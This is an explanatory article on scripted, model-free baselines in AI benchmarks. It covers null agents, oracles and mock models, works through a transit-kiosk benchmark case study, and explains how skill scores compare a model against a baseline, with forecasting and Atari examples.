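# Scripted Baselines in AI Benchmarks: Testing Whether Language-Model Agents Beat Trivial Strategies

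## What is a scripted baseline?

A scripted baseline is a computer program without a language model that researchers run on the same benchmark as the language models they are evaluating. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The program may do nothing, act at random or follow a fixed rule. Its score shows how many points a system can earn without the ability being tested.

In an invented example, a company builds a benchmark out of 100 customer-support cases. In each case, a customer asks for a refund, and the system being tested has to grant or refuse it according to the company's policy. A language model gets 60 cases right. A script that always replies "request denied" without opening the case gets 45 right, because the policy calls for refusal in 45 of the cases. Without the script's score for comparison, the model's score would suggest that it has some grasp of the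 policy.

A script that refuses every request without reading it would score 45%, so the model's 60% is only 15 cases better than a single line of code. Those 15 cases could have come about in different ways. Perhaps the model refused all 45 requests that deserved refusal and granted only 15 of the 55 that deserved a refund, in which case it behaves much like the script. Or it got 30 right in each group, which would mean that it responds to the details of the cases but makes many mistakes of both kinds. A breakdown by type of case could show which happened, but without the script's score there would be little reason to check. If the script had scored 5%, the model's 60% would look like evidence of skill. If it had scored 70%, the company would do better to use the script, at least if a wrongly refused refund costs no more than a wrongly granted one.

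### The parts of a benchmark run

In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, an evaluation has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer for each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The dataset and scorer make up the benchmark. The solver is whatever takes the test, which can be a single model call or an agent that works through many steps with tools.

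In traditional AI, an "agent" is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and *AI Agents That Matter* notes that a thermostat would qualify. People who work with language models use the word more narrowly, usually for a model that takes a series of actions by calling tools, such as a search, a database query, or a terminal command. The broad sense is more useful here because it includes scripts. Harbor, a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line tasks), defines an agent as "a program that completes tasks", which doesn't require a model.

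The harness is the software that shows the agent each task, carries out its actions and records the result. It makes scripted baselines easy to run, because any program that accepts a task and returns something gradable can take the model's place. In *Trying Harbor Framework*, Bohra shows this with a small task about repairing a faulty ledger and four agents that contain no model. One writes no files. Another treats the faulty ledger as correct and writes a flawed repair. A third writes a correct repair, and the last runs the task's stored solution. Harbor grades all four the same way it would grade a commercial coding agent, by checking the files they leave behind.

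A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks. It shows roughly what someone with the ability being tested can do, while a scripted baseline shows what a program without that ability can do. A human baseline is also harder to establish, partly because people's effort varies, which isn't a concern with a script that always refuses refunds. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 517 people for AutumnBench, a set of small grid-world puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. The results varied a lot, often because some participants put in less effort than others, so the researchers took the 80th-percentile score on each problem and combined these into a composite "human" player, which scores 90.2%. Choosing a different percentile would have changed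 the baseline.

### Types of reference

The programs that serve as references run from the completely empty to the nearly all-knowing, and each suits a different question.

| Reference | What it does | Question its score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Takes no action or returns an empty answer | Does the scorer give points for nothing? |
| Constant answer | Gives the same reply to every task | How far does one lucky reply go? |
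| Random agent | Picks among the allowed actions by chance | How much does luck alone earn? |
| Fixed sequence of tool calls | Calls the same tools in the same order every time | How much of the benchmark needs no decision about what to do next? |
| Heuristic policy | Follows a simple rule from the task's domain | Does the model add anything to a rule of thumb? |
| Oracle | Runs a stored correct solution, or acts as a strong reference policy | Is the task solvable, and where is the upper end of the scale? |

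Benchmark builders tend to run both the null agent and the oracle before testing any model. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for Terminal-Bench task writers, requires both. The tests should fail when there is no solution, since otherwise an agent could get full marks by doing nothing, and the oracle has to show that the task is solvable. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* documents a ready-made oracle that runs the task's reference solution instead of calling a model.

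These checks are more than a formality. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to generate and test graders for agent tasks, reports running the stored solutions and a null agent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The stored solution failed its own task's tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Another 10 tasks produced no verdict, and one environment wouldn't build. The fault may lie in the researchers' own set-up rather than in the tasks. Either way, a model's failure on those 22 tasks on the same machines would not have been evidence about the model. The null agent failed all 33 remaining Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 tasks from a second benchmark, TB-Science, as it should.

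An oracle can pass without showing that the task is solvable from its instructions. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns about stored solutions that jump straight to the answer. Suppose the task is to find out why a server is failing. A good reference solution runs commands to investigate before applying a fix. One that applies the fix at once may rely on facts that the instructions never give, in which case it proves only that someone who already knew the answer could write it down.

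A baseline called an "oracle" doesn't always get the top score either. Warrier and colleagues built one for AutumnBench with direct access to the program that runs each puzzle, and it still did significantly worse than their composite human on all three kinds of task. Some puzzles involve chance, which even a perfect copy of the rules can't remove, and on the planning tasks the oracle used a search with a capped depth. The researchers treat its planning score as a reference point, not an upper limit.

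### Two meanings of "mock agent"

Some of these scripts also go by the name of mock agents, and the name has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In software testing, a mock is a stand-in that returns prepared replies, so that developers can check the harness without paying for a model. Inspect Evals is a large collection of benchmarks, and its *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to use a mock called mockllm/model, which keeps the tests repeatable and avoids network calls. Another Python package, MockLLM, reads its replies from a settings file and can imitate network lag. Simulated lag helps developers check whether the software copes with a slow connection, but it doesn't help them measure how many tasks a trivial strategy can pass, and nobody records what score such a mock would get.

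In evaluation, a mock agent is a competitor. It takes the full benchmark, and its score appears in the results beside the models' scores.

Very little code separates the two. *Custom Model Evaluation*, a documentation page for another evaluation framework, EvalScope, gives the full code of a class named MockLLM, described as a "mock model implementation for testing purposes". Like every model in that framework, MockLLM has a `generate` method that receives the conversation so far, the list of available tools and the settings, but it uses none of them. It returns the text the developer has set in an option called `custom_output`, or a stock sentence if that option is empty. The page also shows how to pass a custom model built on the same pattern to the function that runs evaluations, with an example limited to five questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

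EvalScope's mock model becomes a scripted baseline when someone chooses its reply because it might earn points, runs it on every task instead of five, and publishes the score. With custom_output set to "request denied", a run on all 100 refund cases would reproduce the script that scores 45%. On GSM8K, a mock that always replied "4" would score the share of problems whose answer is 4. EvalScope doesn't propose using the mock this way, but doing so requires no new program.

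Other tools allow the same thing. The model types listed in lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.models* include one named "dummy" alongside those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face models. Genkit's *Function mockModel* goes further by letting the developer supply a function that receives the request and computes the reply, which can include tool calls. Such a mock could issue the same tool calls in the same order on every case. It could also grant the refund whenever the customer's message contains the word "damaged", which would make it a heuristic policy regardless of its name in the code.

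A script written for testing can also end up in benchmark results by mistake. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends including a simple "gold" solver (an oracle) to check that the evaluation runs and scores correctly, and giving it a clear name "to avoid accidental use in benchmarks". A gold solver gives the correct answers by design, so a stray run could put a near-perfect score into a results table meant for models. A stray test mock would add an unexplained, very low score.

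### Why a percentage has no zero point of its own

An agent without the ability a benchmark tests can still score above 0%, and a percentage alone doesn't show how far above. On a yes-or-no test, such an agent scores about 50%, while one that scores 0% over a hundred questions almost certainly knows the answers and is giving the opposite ones. On other benchmarks, the score of an agent without the ability depends on how many options each question has, how unevenly the correct answers are distributed, and how many tasks an agent can finish by accident.

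The ignorance score can vary widely within a single benchmark. In one kind of AutumnBench task, the player picks the missing part of a picture from six options, so a random agent scores about 17%. In the planning tasks, the player has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement. Warrier and colleagues found that an agent pressing buttons at random for up to 1,000 steps succeeds with an average probability of 0.399. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, scored 44.2% on the picture tasks and 55.8% on planning. Its raw score is more than eleven points higher on planning, but its margin over the random agent is larger on the picture tasks, at about 27 points compared with 16.

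That comparison is rough. The random agent's figure averages about 50 runs per puzzle, while the model had one attempt at each. The random agent's results also varied widely between puzzles. It reached the goal every time in nine of the 43 and never in thirteen. In the third kind of task, the player must notice when one of the puzzle's rules changes. The random agent set off the change with a mean probability of 0.80, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19.8%. The gap doesn't mean the model did worse than chance, because only noticing the change earns points, and the random agent's figure counts how often it set off the change. A reference score is useful for comparison only when it measures the same thing as the model's score.

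Some benchmarks set the zero point of their scale at the score of a scripted baseline. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models predict the way groups of people spread their answers across a set of options. A score of 100 means the prediction matches the human answers perfectly, and 0 is the score of a program that spreads its prediction evenly over all the options. A negative score means the model did worse than this program, which ignores the question.

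Once a reference score is on the table, it can expose two quite different failures. One is a benchmark that is too easy to pass. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as the software behind a transit kiosk, includes a script that calls the route planner, then the fare calculator, then the tool that submits the result, always in that order. It takes what it needs about times and disruptions from structured fields in each case. The script reaches 77.1 on the overall score. Ministral 8B, one of the language models in the comparison, reaches 85.68, which sounds like a model that has nearly mastered the job until one sees that a fixed routine gets most of the way there. It would be too harsh to call the benchmark broken, though. When its builders compared the script with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the model gained little on routes and fares but more than ten points in every category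 that calls for a decision about the particular case. Those categories are where the benchmark tests something that the routine can't do. (On some other benchmarks even a null agent picks up points.)

The other failure is in the model, which can do worse than a trivial strategy. Ten of the 45 models in *SimBench* scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than a guess that gives every option equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier, and *SimBench* directs its warning at the smaller and less capable ones, so the negative scores are evidence about those ten models and not about language models in general.

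## How is a scripted agent built, and what may it know?

A model that scores below a script may have lost to a simple rule or to a program with more information about the task. Telling which requires knowing how the script works and what it can read. Remco Hendriks's kiosk benchmark, *MetroLLM-Bench*, is useful to examine because it reports the script's results by type of case, and its release includes the script's code and the cases.

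### The kiosk task

Metro ticket machines run on fixed programs, so when a station closes or a fare changes, somebody has to write, test and install new code. Hendriks tests having a language model make the machine's decisions instead. The model works from a "framebook", a written description of the metro system's fare rules, opening hours, terminology and local customs, so an operator could change the rules by editing text.

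The benchmark has 955 cases from six real systems, ranging in size from Doha Metro, with 37 stations, to the Beijing Subway, with 414. The cases fall into eleven categories, which cover plain routing and fare requests as well as disruptions, accessibility, opening hours, policy changes and attempts to trick the kiosk. In each case, the model gets the framebook and the details of a passenger's request. It can call six tools: a route planner, a fare calculator, a disruption feed, a knowledge base, a station lookup and a line lookup.

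To finish, the model calls a submission tool with everything the kiosk needs to respond, including one of five outcomes (such as "route and fare ready" or "service unavailable"), a message for the passenger and, where it applies, a price. If the submission breaks the required format, the server returns the errors and the model can try again, within a limit of twenty rounds of tool calls.

In one case, a passenger in Oakland wants to go to Embarcadero station in San Francisco, but the tunnel under the bay is closed for seismic work. The model should find the closure in the disruption feed, plan and price a route to West Oakland instead, and tell the passenger about the free replacement bus. A kiosk that only planned and priced the usual route would sell a ticket for a train that isn't running.

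Scoring has two tiers. Tier 1 has fourteen checks that ordinary code can make, such as whether the route and fare are right and whether the kiosk can display the result. Tier 2 has eight checks on the quality of the content, such as whether the advice is safe. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, judges six of these. The composite score is the percentage of available points earned across both tiers. Each case has several checks, so a system can get the main decision wrong and still earn a good part of the points.

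### The script

Hendriks wrote the script to estimate how much of the benchmark a fixed sequence of tool calls could solve. It plans a route, prices it and submits the result, always in that order. For opening hours and disruptions, it reads structured fields in the case file. In outline, it looks like this (the field names are illustrative, and so is the way the two checks feed into the outcome):

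```
for each case:
    route   = route_planner(case.origin, case.destination)
    fare    = fare_calculator(route, case.passengers)
    closed  = check_hours(case.time_fields)
    blocked = check_disruption(case.disruption_fields)
    outcome = fixed_rule(closed, blocked)
    submit_assistant_state(outcome, route, fare)
```

On the 238 cases that Hendriks set aside for testing, this routine scores 84.6 on Tier 1 and 77.1 on the composite. Its Tier 1 score is close to those of some real models, such as Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B at 85.23. The best model on that tier, Qwen3.6-27B, scores 93.63. On the composite, the routine is almost 15 points behind the leader, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which scores 92.03. The routine's composite is 7.5 points lower than its Tier 1 score, while no ranked model drops by more than about three. A fixed routine scores much better on the mechanical checks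 than on the ones about what the passenger is told.

### Reading the score category by category

The script does very well on some kinds of case and badly on others. Hendriks breaks down the results by category for seven of the stronger models, and the table compares the script with the best of the seven in each of five categories.

| Category | Script | Best of seven models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
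| Routing | 93.5 | 97.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.2 |
| Fare | 91.7 | 97.7 (fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B) | 6.0 |
| Policy | 73.3 | 96.9 (GPT-5.6 Sol and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B) | 23.6 |
| Accessibility | 69.7 | 91.1 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 21.4 |
| Temporal | 52.1 | 87.2 (GPT-5.4) | 35.1 |

The script also scores 82.1 on cases about local customs and 68.9 on "compound stress" cases, which combine several difficulties. Using the best model in each row slightly favors the models, but the pattern doesn't depend on that choice. On routing and fares, the tools provide most of what is needed, so a model can add little. The script falls far behind the models when a case depends on the time of day or a passenger's mobility.

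None of this is visible in the 77.1, which depends heavily on the mix of cases. If Hendriks had written twice as many routing cases and half as many temporal ones, the script's total would have risen and the models' lead would have shrunk, without any change to the systems.

The total also hides differences between models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at a very high reasoning setting, have nearly the same composite score (90.45 and 89.82), so both beat the script by about 13 points overall. But GPT-5.4 beats it by 35 points on temporal cases and only 8 on accessibility, while GPT-5.6 Sol beats it by 16.5 points on temporal cases and 21 on accessibility. An operator mainly concerned about passengers who need lifts would therefore choose GPT-5.6 Sol, while one mainly concerned about the last train would choose GPT-5.4.

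These category scores are based on only 22 temporal cases, 20 accessibility cases and 11 compound stress cases. A 35-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, but the four- and six-point gaps on routing and fares could easily change if Hendriks drew another sample.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) turns this way of reading results into a scoring rule. The setting is a bank checking its own credit-risk models, where automated tests already catch many faults. An agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that those tests don't report.

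To test the rule, Ahmadi Achachlouei ran five scripted policies on six synthetic cases containing five faults. One of them, the "parrot", repeats whatever the automated tests have reported, so it finds the three faults that the tests had already found and misses the other two. Another script asks for more evidence on every case, and it also gets three out of five. Ahmadi Achachlouei hasn't yet tested a language model this way, so the results are evidence only about the scoring rule. The same rule would suit the kiosk, where one could count the cases that a model handles correctly and the script doesn't.

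### What the script can read

The kiosk script doesn't see quite what the models see. A model learns about a closure from its prompt or from the disruption feed, and then has to work out what the closure means for this passenger. The script gets the time and disruption details from labelled fields. Hendriks designed the prompts and tools to supply every fact a case needs, so the script has no secret facts about closures. It has the same facts, already sorted. (In one case, the advantage runs the other way. The kiosk in Atlanta is supposed to state a rule about eating and drinking that appears nowhere in the supplied material, so a model could know it only from its training.)

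The script reads labelled fields, which should make it stronger than a fixed routine limited to what the models see. If so, 77.1 is a somewhat high estimate of such a routine's score, and the models' margins over the script are somewhat smaller than their margins over that routine would be. The advantage can't be very large, though, because the script does worst, among the reported categories, on the temporal cases, where it reads the time fields directly.

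Each case record contains the correct answer as well as the events and the context, so a script that can open the record could also read the answer. Hendriks' script doesn't, or it would score far more than 52.1 on temporal cases.

Some scripts legitimately read the answers. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents spend money sensibly while answering questions. Every tool has a price in abstract units (a keyword search costs 18, a deep-research tool 260 and paging a human 520), and a run that goes over its budget fails. Four rows in the results are labelled "scripted". These scripts choose their tools by a fixed rule and receive the correct answer as soon as they reach a step that would reveal it. Their scores therefore measure whether the rule's spending fits the task, not the ability to work out an answer.

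One of these scripts, a one-line rule that always chooses expensive research, passes 76.3% of the tasks. Claude Code running Opus 4.8, the best language-model agent in the study, passes 65.1%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the script never had to answer a question and Claude's runs weren't held to the same price list. Wu and colleagues say that these scripts are "not information-fair competitors" and keep them out of the ranking.

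The script's 76.3% comes from passing all 222 tasks that leave room for expensive choices and 10 of the 82 tasks where the agent ought to save money. Claude Code passes 54% of the first group and 96% of the second. Wu and colleagues also report each system's score on its worse group, which is 12.2% for the script and 53.6% for Claude Code.

A scripted agent can use the same interface as the models and still have more information than they do. The AutumnBench oracle built by Warrier and colleagues observes and acts through the same visual interface and task functions as the models, but it also has the program that runs each puzzle. This extra knowledge suits an oracle, which is meant to show what full knowledge can achieve, but it would spoil the comparison if given to a baseline meant to represent a system without the ability being tested.

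### What the script's author knows

A script can also benefit from what its author knows. Hendriks wrote the kiosk cases with AI assistance. A generator program combines templates for each category with lists of station pairs and disruptions, then computes the correct route and fare from a network graph and a fare engine. The kiosk's tools presumably use the same graph and engine. If so, a script that passes on their output will almost automatically get routes and fares right, which fits its scores above 90 in both categories.

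This inside knowledge probably matters little for routing and fares, since any programmer who saw the list of tools would think of the same three calls. It could matter more for the time and disruption checks, because someone who has seen the templates knows which fields determine the outcome.

A script's author can also stop too early. In the Oakland case, a better script might detect the closure, plan a route to the nearest open station and price that route. Hendriks aimed for a simple routine, so its score of 77.1 is a lower bound on what is possible without a model, and a more patient programmer might score much higher.

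### Models below the script, and models left out

Three of the 23 ranked models have a lower composite score than the script: Mistral Nemo 12B (56.67, about 20 points lower), Qwen3.5-0.8B (59.98, 17 points lower) and Qwen3.5-2B (71.90, 5 points lower). A version of the 2B model that Hendriks fine-tuned for the kiosk beats the script by 2.59 points on the composite but trails it by 3.40 on Tier 1. All of these models are small. The larger ones, including every OpenAI model in the study, beat the script on both measures. Hendriks ran no Claude model as an agent, partly because a Claude model does the judging.

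Hendriks tested 26 models but ranked only 23. Two small Gemma models, E2B and E4B, used up all twenty rounds without a valid submission in 28 to 33% of cases, and 74.5% of Llama 3.1-8B's cases ended in an error. Their raw composite scores are 42.8 for E2B, 66.8 for E4B and 38.7 for Llama, all below the script's score. Including these three raises the number of models that score below the script from three of 23 to six of 26.

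Hendriks leaves them out, reasoning that their zeros come from failing to complete the protocol and so aren't comparable with the scores of models that finish. This argument has some merit. The two Gemma models almost never invent a tool or stray from the kiosk's business, but about half of their attempts to submit fail the format check. Gemma's native tool-call format differs from the harness's, which may contribute to these failures, although the larger Gemma 4 26B manages fine.

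For a comparison with a script, however, the exclusion is hard to defend. Submitting something the kiosk can display is part of the job, and a model's good choice of tools doesn't help a passenger if the screen freezes. The script's author could write it to fit the format, so excluding models that can't manage the format removes the cases where the script has its biggest advantage. Hendriks publishes the raw scores, so readers can add the three excluded models back in.

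Other researchers count a missing answer as a wrong one. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asks agents to measure a material's thermal properties with the help of a simulator that may be faulty, and to give a range for each value. If an agent never submits, its ranges count as having missed the true values. An agent that reaches the turn limit gets one last turn in which it can only submit, so it is less likely to fail the whole task merely because it ran out of turns. Ahmadi Achachlouei also counts missing and invalid outputs as misses, and shows how much this can change the miss rate. If an agent finds one of two hidden faults and returns an unreadable report on the other, dropping that report gives a miss rate of 0%, while counting it as a miss gives 50%.

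### Choices that apply to any script

Ideally, a script gets the same observations as the models and nothing else. If that isn't practical, its author should list the extra fields so that readers can work out which side they favour. Numbers inside a rule can also carry extra information, which is easy to overlook. For example, a shop script that reorders goods up to a fixed level needs a figure for that level, and an author who has read the simulator's code can pick a very good one.

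The script should also use the same tools as the models and be scored by the same grader. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, does this with its oracle, replaying the correct actions through the models' harness and grader before testing any model. A script that bypassed the harness would avoid any difficulties the harness causes, which can be large. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one harness and 55.4% in another.

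A script can score well because the harness enforces the rules for it. In a booking test from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a script with no memory books every request. It scores 1.00 in one set-up because a gate in the harness refuses the bookings that the gate has marked as breaking the rules. A model's high score in that set-up would therefore be evidence about the gate rather than the model.

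Step limits are hard to make equal because the same limit can constrain one side and not the other. The kiosk script needs only three tool calls, so it never comes near twenty rounds. Models can also run out of output allowance. Under Hendriks' standard settings, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning before it submitted anything, and it scored 89.48 on Tier 1, 4.9 points above the script. With a larger allowance and the decoding settings its developer recommends, it scored 92.20, or 7.6 points above the script, so more than a third of that lead came from settings that don't affect the script.

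With a search program, computing power matters as well as the number of moves. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) runs three baselines on ten board games, with the same opponents, seats and random seeds for each. On the arena's main measure, random play averages 0.8%, a player that chooses moves using a fixed set of scores averages 10.0%, and a tree search using those same scores averages 44.6%. The search can try up to 1,024 continuations in the game's own simulator before each move. It is scripted in the sense that it contains no language model, but calling it a trivial strategy would be a stretch.

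An author who can see the models' results can keep adjusting the script until it wins, or stop improving it while it still loses. Fixing the rules beforehand prevents both. The kiosk paper doesn't say whether Hendriks did this, but Weston and colleagues did. Before running any model, they checked that their scripts ranked in the intended order on every type of task, from an oracle with the true values at the top, through a careful heuristic, to naive curve-fitting at the bottom. They also froze the 93 test tasks and used checksums to reveal any later change. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the main runs, they added it under a plan registered in advance, with the same tasks, prompt, tools and limits.

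Fixed rules can still be updated between rounds. Ahmadi Achachlouei freezes the automated tests during each round, then adds any check that an agent's discovery has shown to be worth automating. After one such update, the parrot went from three faults to four with no change to its code, while its credit for finding anything new stayed at zero. Some authors use an automated search to tune the numbers in a script, which can make it much harder to beat, but the search then needs practice cases separate from the test.

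Releasing a scripted agent's code lets other people check how it was built and what it knows, and rerun it when the benchmark changes. Hendriks ships the kiosk script in the same repository as the harness and the cases. The cases have been public since June 2026, and two of the ranked models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B, came out that August, so their training data may have included them. That could raise the models' scores over time without changing the script's.

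## How is a model's score measured against a baseline?

Much of the arithmetic for comparing a system with a trivial rule comes from weather forecasting, where it grew out of a dispute over tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted daily whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sorts all 2,803 forecasts by what Finley predicted and what happened.

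| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

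Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado appeared 28% of the time when he forecast one and 0.9% of the time when he forecast none. A town deciding when to send people to their cellars would have been better off with Finley's forecasts than with Gilbert's rule, which never warns anyone. The percentage correct doesn't reflect this because it gives missed tornadoes and false alarms equal weight. The meteorologist Köppen preferred to report both frequencies. He thought putting a single number on the worth of a prediction was almost as impossible as putting one on the worth of a person or a nation.

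### The skill score

Most people who run benchmarks want a single number. The simplest is the difference between the two scores, which puts Finley 1.6 points below the constant forecast. That deficit is larger than it looks, because the constant forecast was only 1.8 points short of a perfect score.

The skill score is the model's score minus the baseline's score, divided by the headroom. The headroom is the distance from the baseline's score, called the floor, to an upper reference such as a perfect score or an oracle's score.

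```
skill = (model - floor) / (upper reference - floor)
```

A system that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the upper reference scores 1. For Finley, with a perfect record as the upper reference, the skill score is (2,708 - 2,752) / (2,803 - 2,752), which is -44/51, or about -0.86. He got 44 fewer forecasts right than the constant forecast did, while a perfect forecaster would have got 51 more right.

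Some benchmarks measure a cost or an error, so lower is better. Reversing both subtractions keeps the sign easy to read:

```
skill = (floor cost - model cost) / (floor cost - upper reference cost)
```

If a perfect system would have a cost of zero, this simplifies to 1 minus the model's cost divided by the floor's.

On the transit-kiosk benchmark, Ministral 8B scores 85.68 and the script scores 77.1. With 100 as the upper reference, the model's skill score is (85.68 − 77.1)/(100 − 77.1) = 8.58/22.9, or 0.37.

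A model's skill score depends heavily on which script is used as the floor. In the invented refund benchmark, the company chose a script that always refuses the refund. The model got 60 cases right and the script got 45, which gives a skill score of 15/55, or 0.27. A script that always grants the refund would be a stronger baseline, because it would get the other 55 cases right. Against that script, the model's skill score is only 5/45, or 0.11.

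Meteorologists generally agree that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, according to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. The usual candidates are persistence, which forecasts no change from the latest observation, and climatology, which forecasts the long-term average. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting time series, uses persistence as its baseline.

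### The same formula under other names

Several well-known measures are skill scores with particular references built in.

| Measure | Floor | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The agreement that chance alone would produce | Perfect agreement |
| Brier skill score | The error of a reference forecast, usually the base rate | Zero error |
| Human-normalised Atari score | Random play | A professional human player |

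Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree, such as a model's answers and the correct ones. Meteorologists call it the Heidke skill score, and the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists it as a form of the general skill score. Its baseline is a guesser who gives each answer as often as the system does, but at random. A guesser who said "tornado" on 100 random occasions out of Finley's 2,803 would be right about 2,655.6 times on average. Finley was right 52.4 times more than that, out of a possible 147.4 more, so his score is about 0.36.

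The same forecasts have a skill of -0.86 against the constant forecast and +0.36 against the random guesser, which is much easier to beat because it is right only 94.7% of the time. M. H. Doolittle calculated the positive figure in 1888 but, according to Murphy, didn't claim that it had any scientific value.

The Brier skill score is for forecasts that give a probability. It is based on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate *b* (the share of questions that turn out "yes") can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 - *b*). This is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when 5% do, so the forecaster looks far better in the second case without knowing anything about any particular question. For this reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating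 Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against comparing raw Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to other information. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, the constant base-rate forecast had a Brier score of 0.216. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186, a skill of 0.030/0.216, or 0.14. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234, a skill of -0.08. Li and colleagues set the constant forecast to the share of "yes" outcomes in the same period, which no forecaster could have known beforehand. Murphy notes that a baseline set this way understates skill.

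Even measures with the same name can use different baselines. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on forecasts of world events, also reports a Brier skill score, but an agent gets 0 for offering no forecast. In one of its worked examples, a forecaster gives the eventual Super Bowl winner a 15% chance and another team 55%, and scores below zero. A score of 0.1 on this scale means doing better than giving no forecast, while on Li and colleagues' questions it would mean doing better than the base rate.

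Research on game-playing programs uses a random agent as the baseline. On the Atari game Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and a professional human averages 30.5. A program that scores 16.1 has gained 14.4 of the 28.8 points between them, so its human-normalised score is 0.5. A program that outscores the human gets a normalised score above 1, so 59.3 points would give 2.0. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses reference scores that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. Keeping these scores fixed lets researchers compare results a decade apart.

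### Where the ratio breaks down

When the gap between the random and human scores is small, a few extra points can change a skill score greatly, because that gap is the denominator. In the reference scores in *Atari-5* (2022), random play averages -18.55 in the basketball game Double Dunk and the human averages -16.4. The gap is only 2.15 points, so each extra point adds 0.47 to the skill score, compared with 0.03 in Breakout. A program that tied its games would get a skill score of 8.6, which could outweigh real progress elsewhere in an average over many games.

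*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, tried dividing each program's score by a random agent's. Random play in Freeway scores close to zero, so programs with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. The paper also tried a scale from the worst to the best of 37 simple baselines, most built around a single action. This scale doesn't rely on one random agent, but its range can still be narrow if all the baselines play equally badly.

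Worse, headroom can be negative, as in Video Pinball, where random play scores higher than the human reference. Under the ordinary formula, a program that beat both would get a negative score. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) follows earlier work in dividing by the absolute value of the headroom, which makes that program's score positive. But the human reference would then score -1, so 1.0 would no longer mean human-level play. Video Pinball also had a large effect on the average across games. Leaving such a case out of the average, and saying so, is more honest than repairing the formula.

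Scores are also harder to compare when the references change over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescaled its results between a weaker and a stronger model, and replaced the stronger one as better models became available. According to the report, combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. The report also keeps scores that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Raising negative scores to zero would make Finley appear to match the constant forecast.

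Averages can reverse the result. Suppose the refund company adds up what wrong decisions cost it over two months and uses an experienced clerk as the upper reference.

| | Script | Clerk | Model | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | $1,000 | $900 | $900 | 1.00 |
| Busy month | $10,000 | $6,000 | $11,200 | -0.30 |
| Both months together | $11,000 | $6,900 | $12,100 | -0.27 |

The company would have saved $1,100 by using the script, even though the average of the two monthly skill scores is +0.35, which suggests that the model is well ahead. The average weights both months equally, but the quiet month had only $100 of headroom and the busy month had $4,000.

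Some benchmark builders use a geometric mean instead. *How not to lie with statistics*, a classic article on benchmark results, recommends it for normalised scores. *fev-bench* (2025), another time-series benchmark, divides the model's error by the baseline's on each task, limits the result to between 0.01 and 100, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. Halving the error on one task therefore cancels out doubling it on another. For the refund company, the ratios are 0.90 and 1.12 and their geometric mean is about 1.004, so the model and the script look almost equal. This is less misleading than +0.35, but it still doesn't show the $1,100.

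When results are in units that can be added, such as money, it is safer to total the costs first and then calculate one skill score. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) computes skill this way, from average scores. Points from different Atari games can't sensibly be added, so some average of ratios is hard to avoid there.

### What to report beside it

The raw difference between the model's score and the baseline's is in the benchmark's own units and avoids the problems that dividing can cause. "The model cost $1,100 more than the script" is also easier to act on than a skill score of -0.27.

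Counting the cases in which the model beats the script also helps, because a few extreme cases can't dominate a count. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an inventory simulation, excludes one run with negative headroom from its skill scores but includes it in this count. However, a count ignores the size of each win or loss. The refund model won one month and lost the other, so by this count it looks tied with the script.

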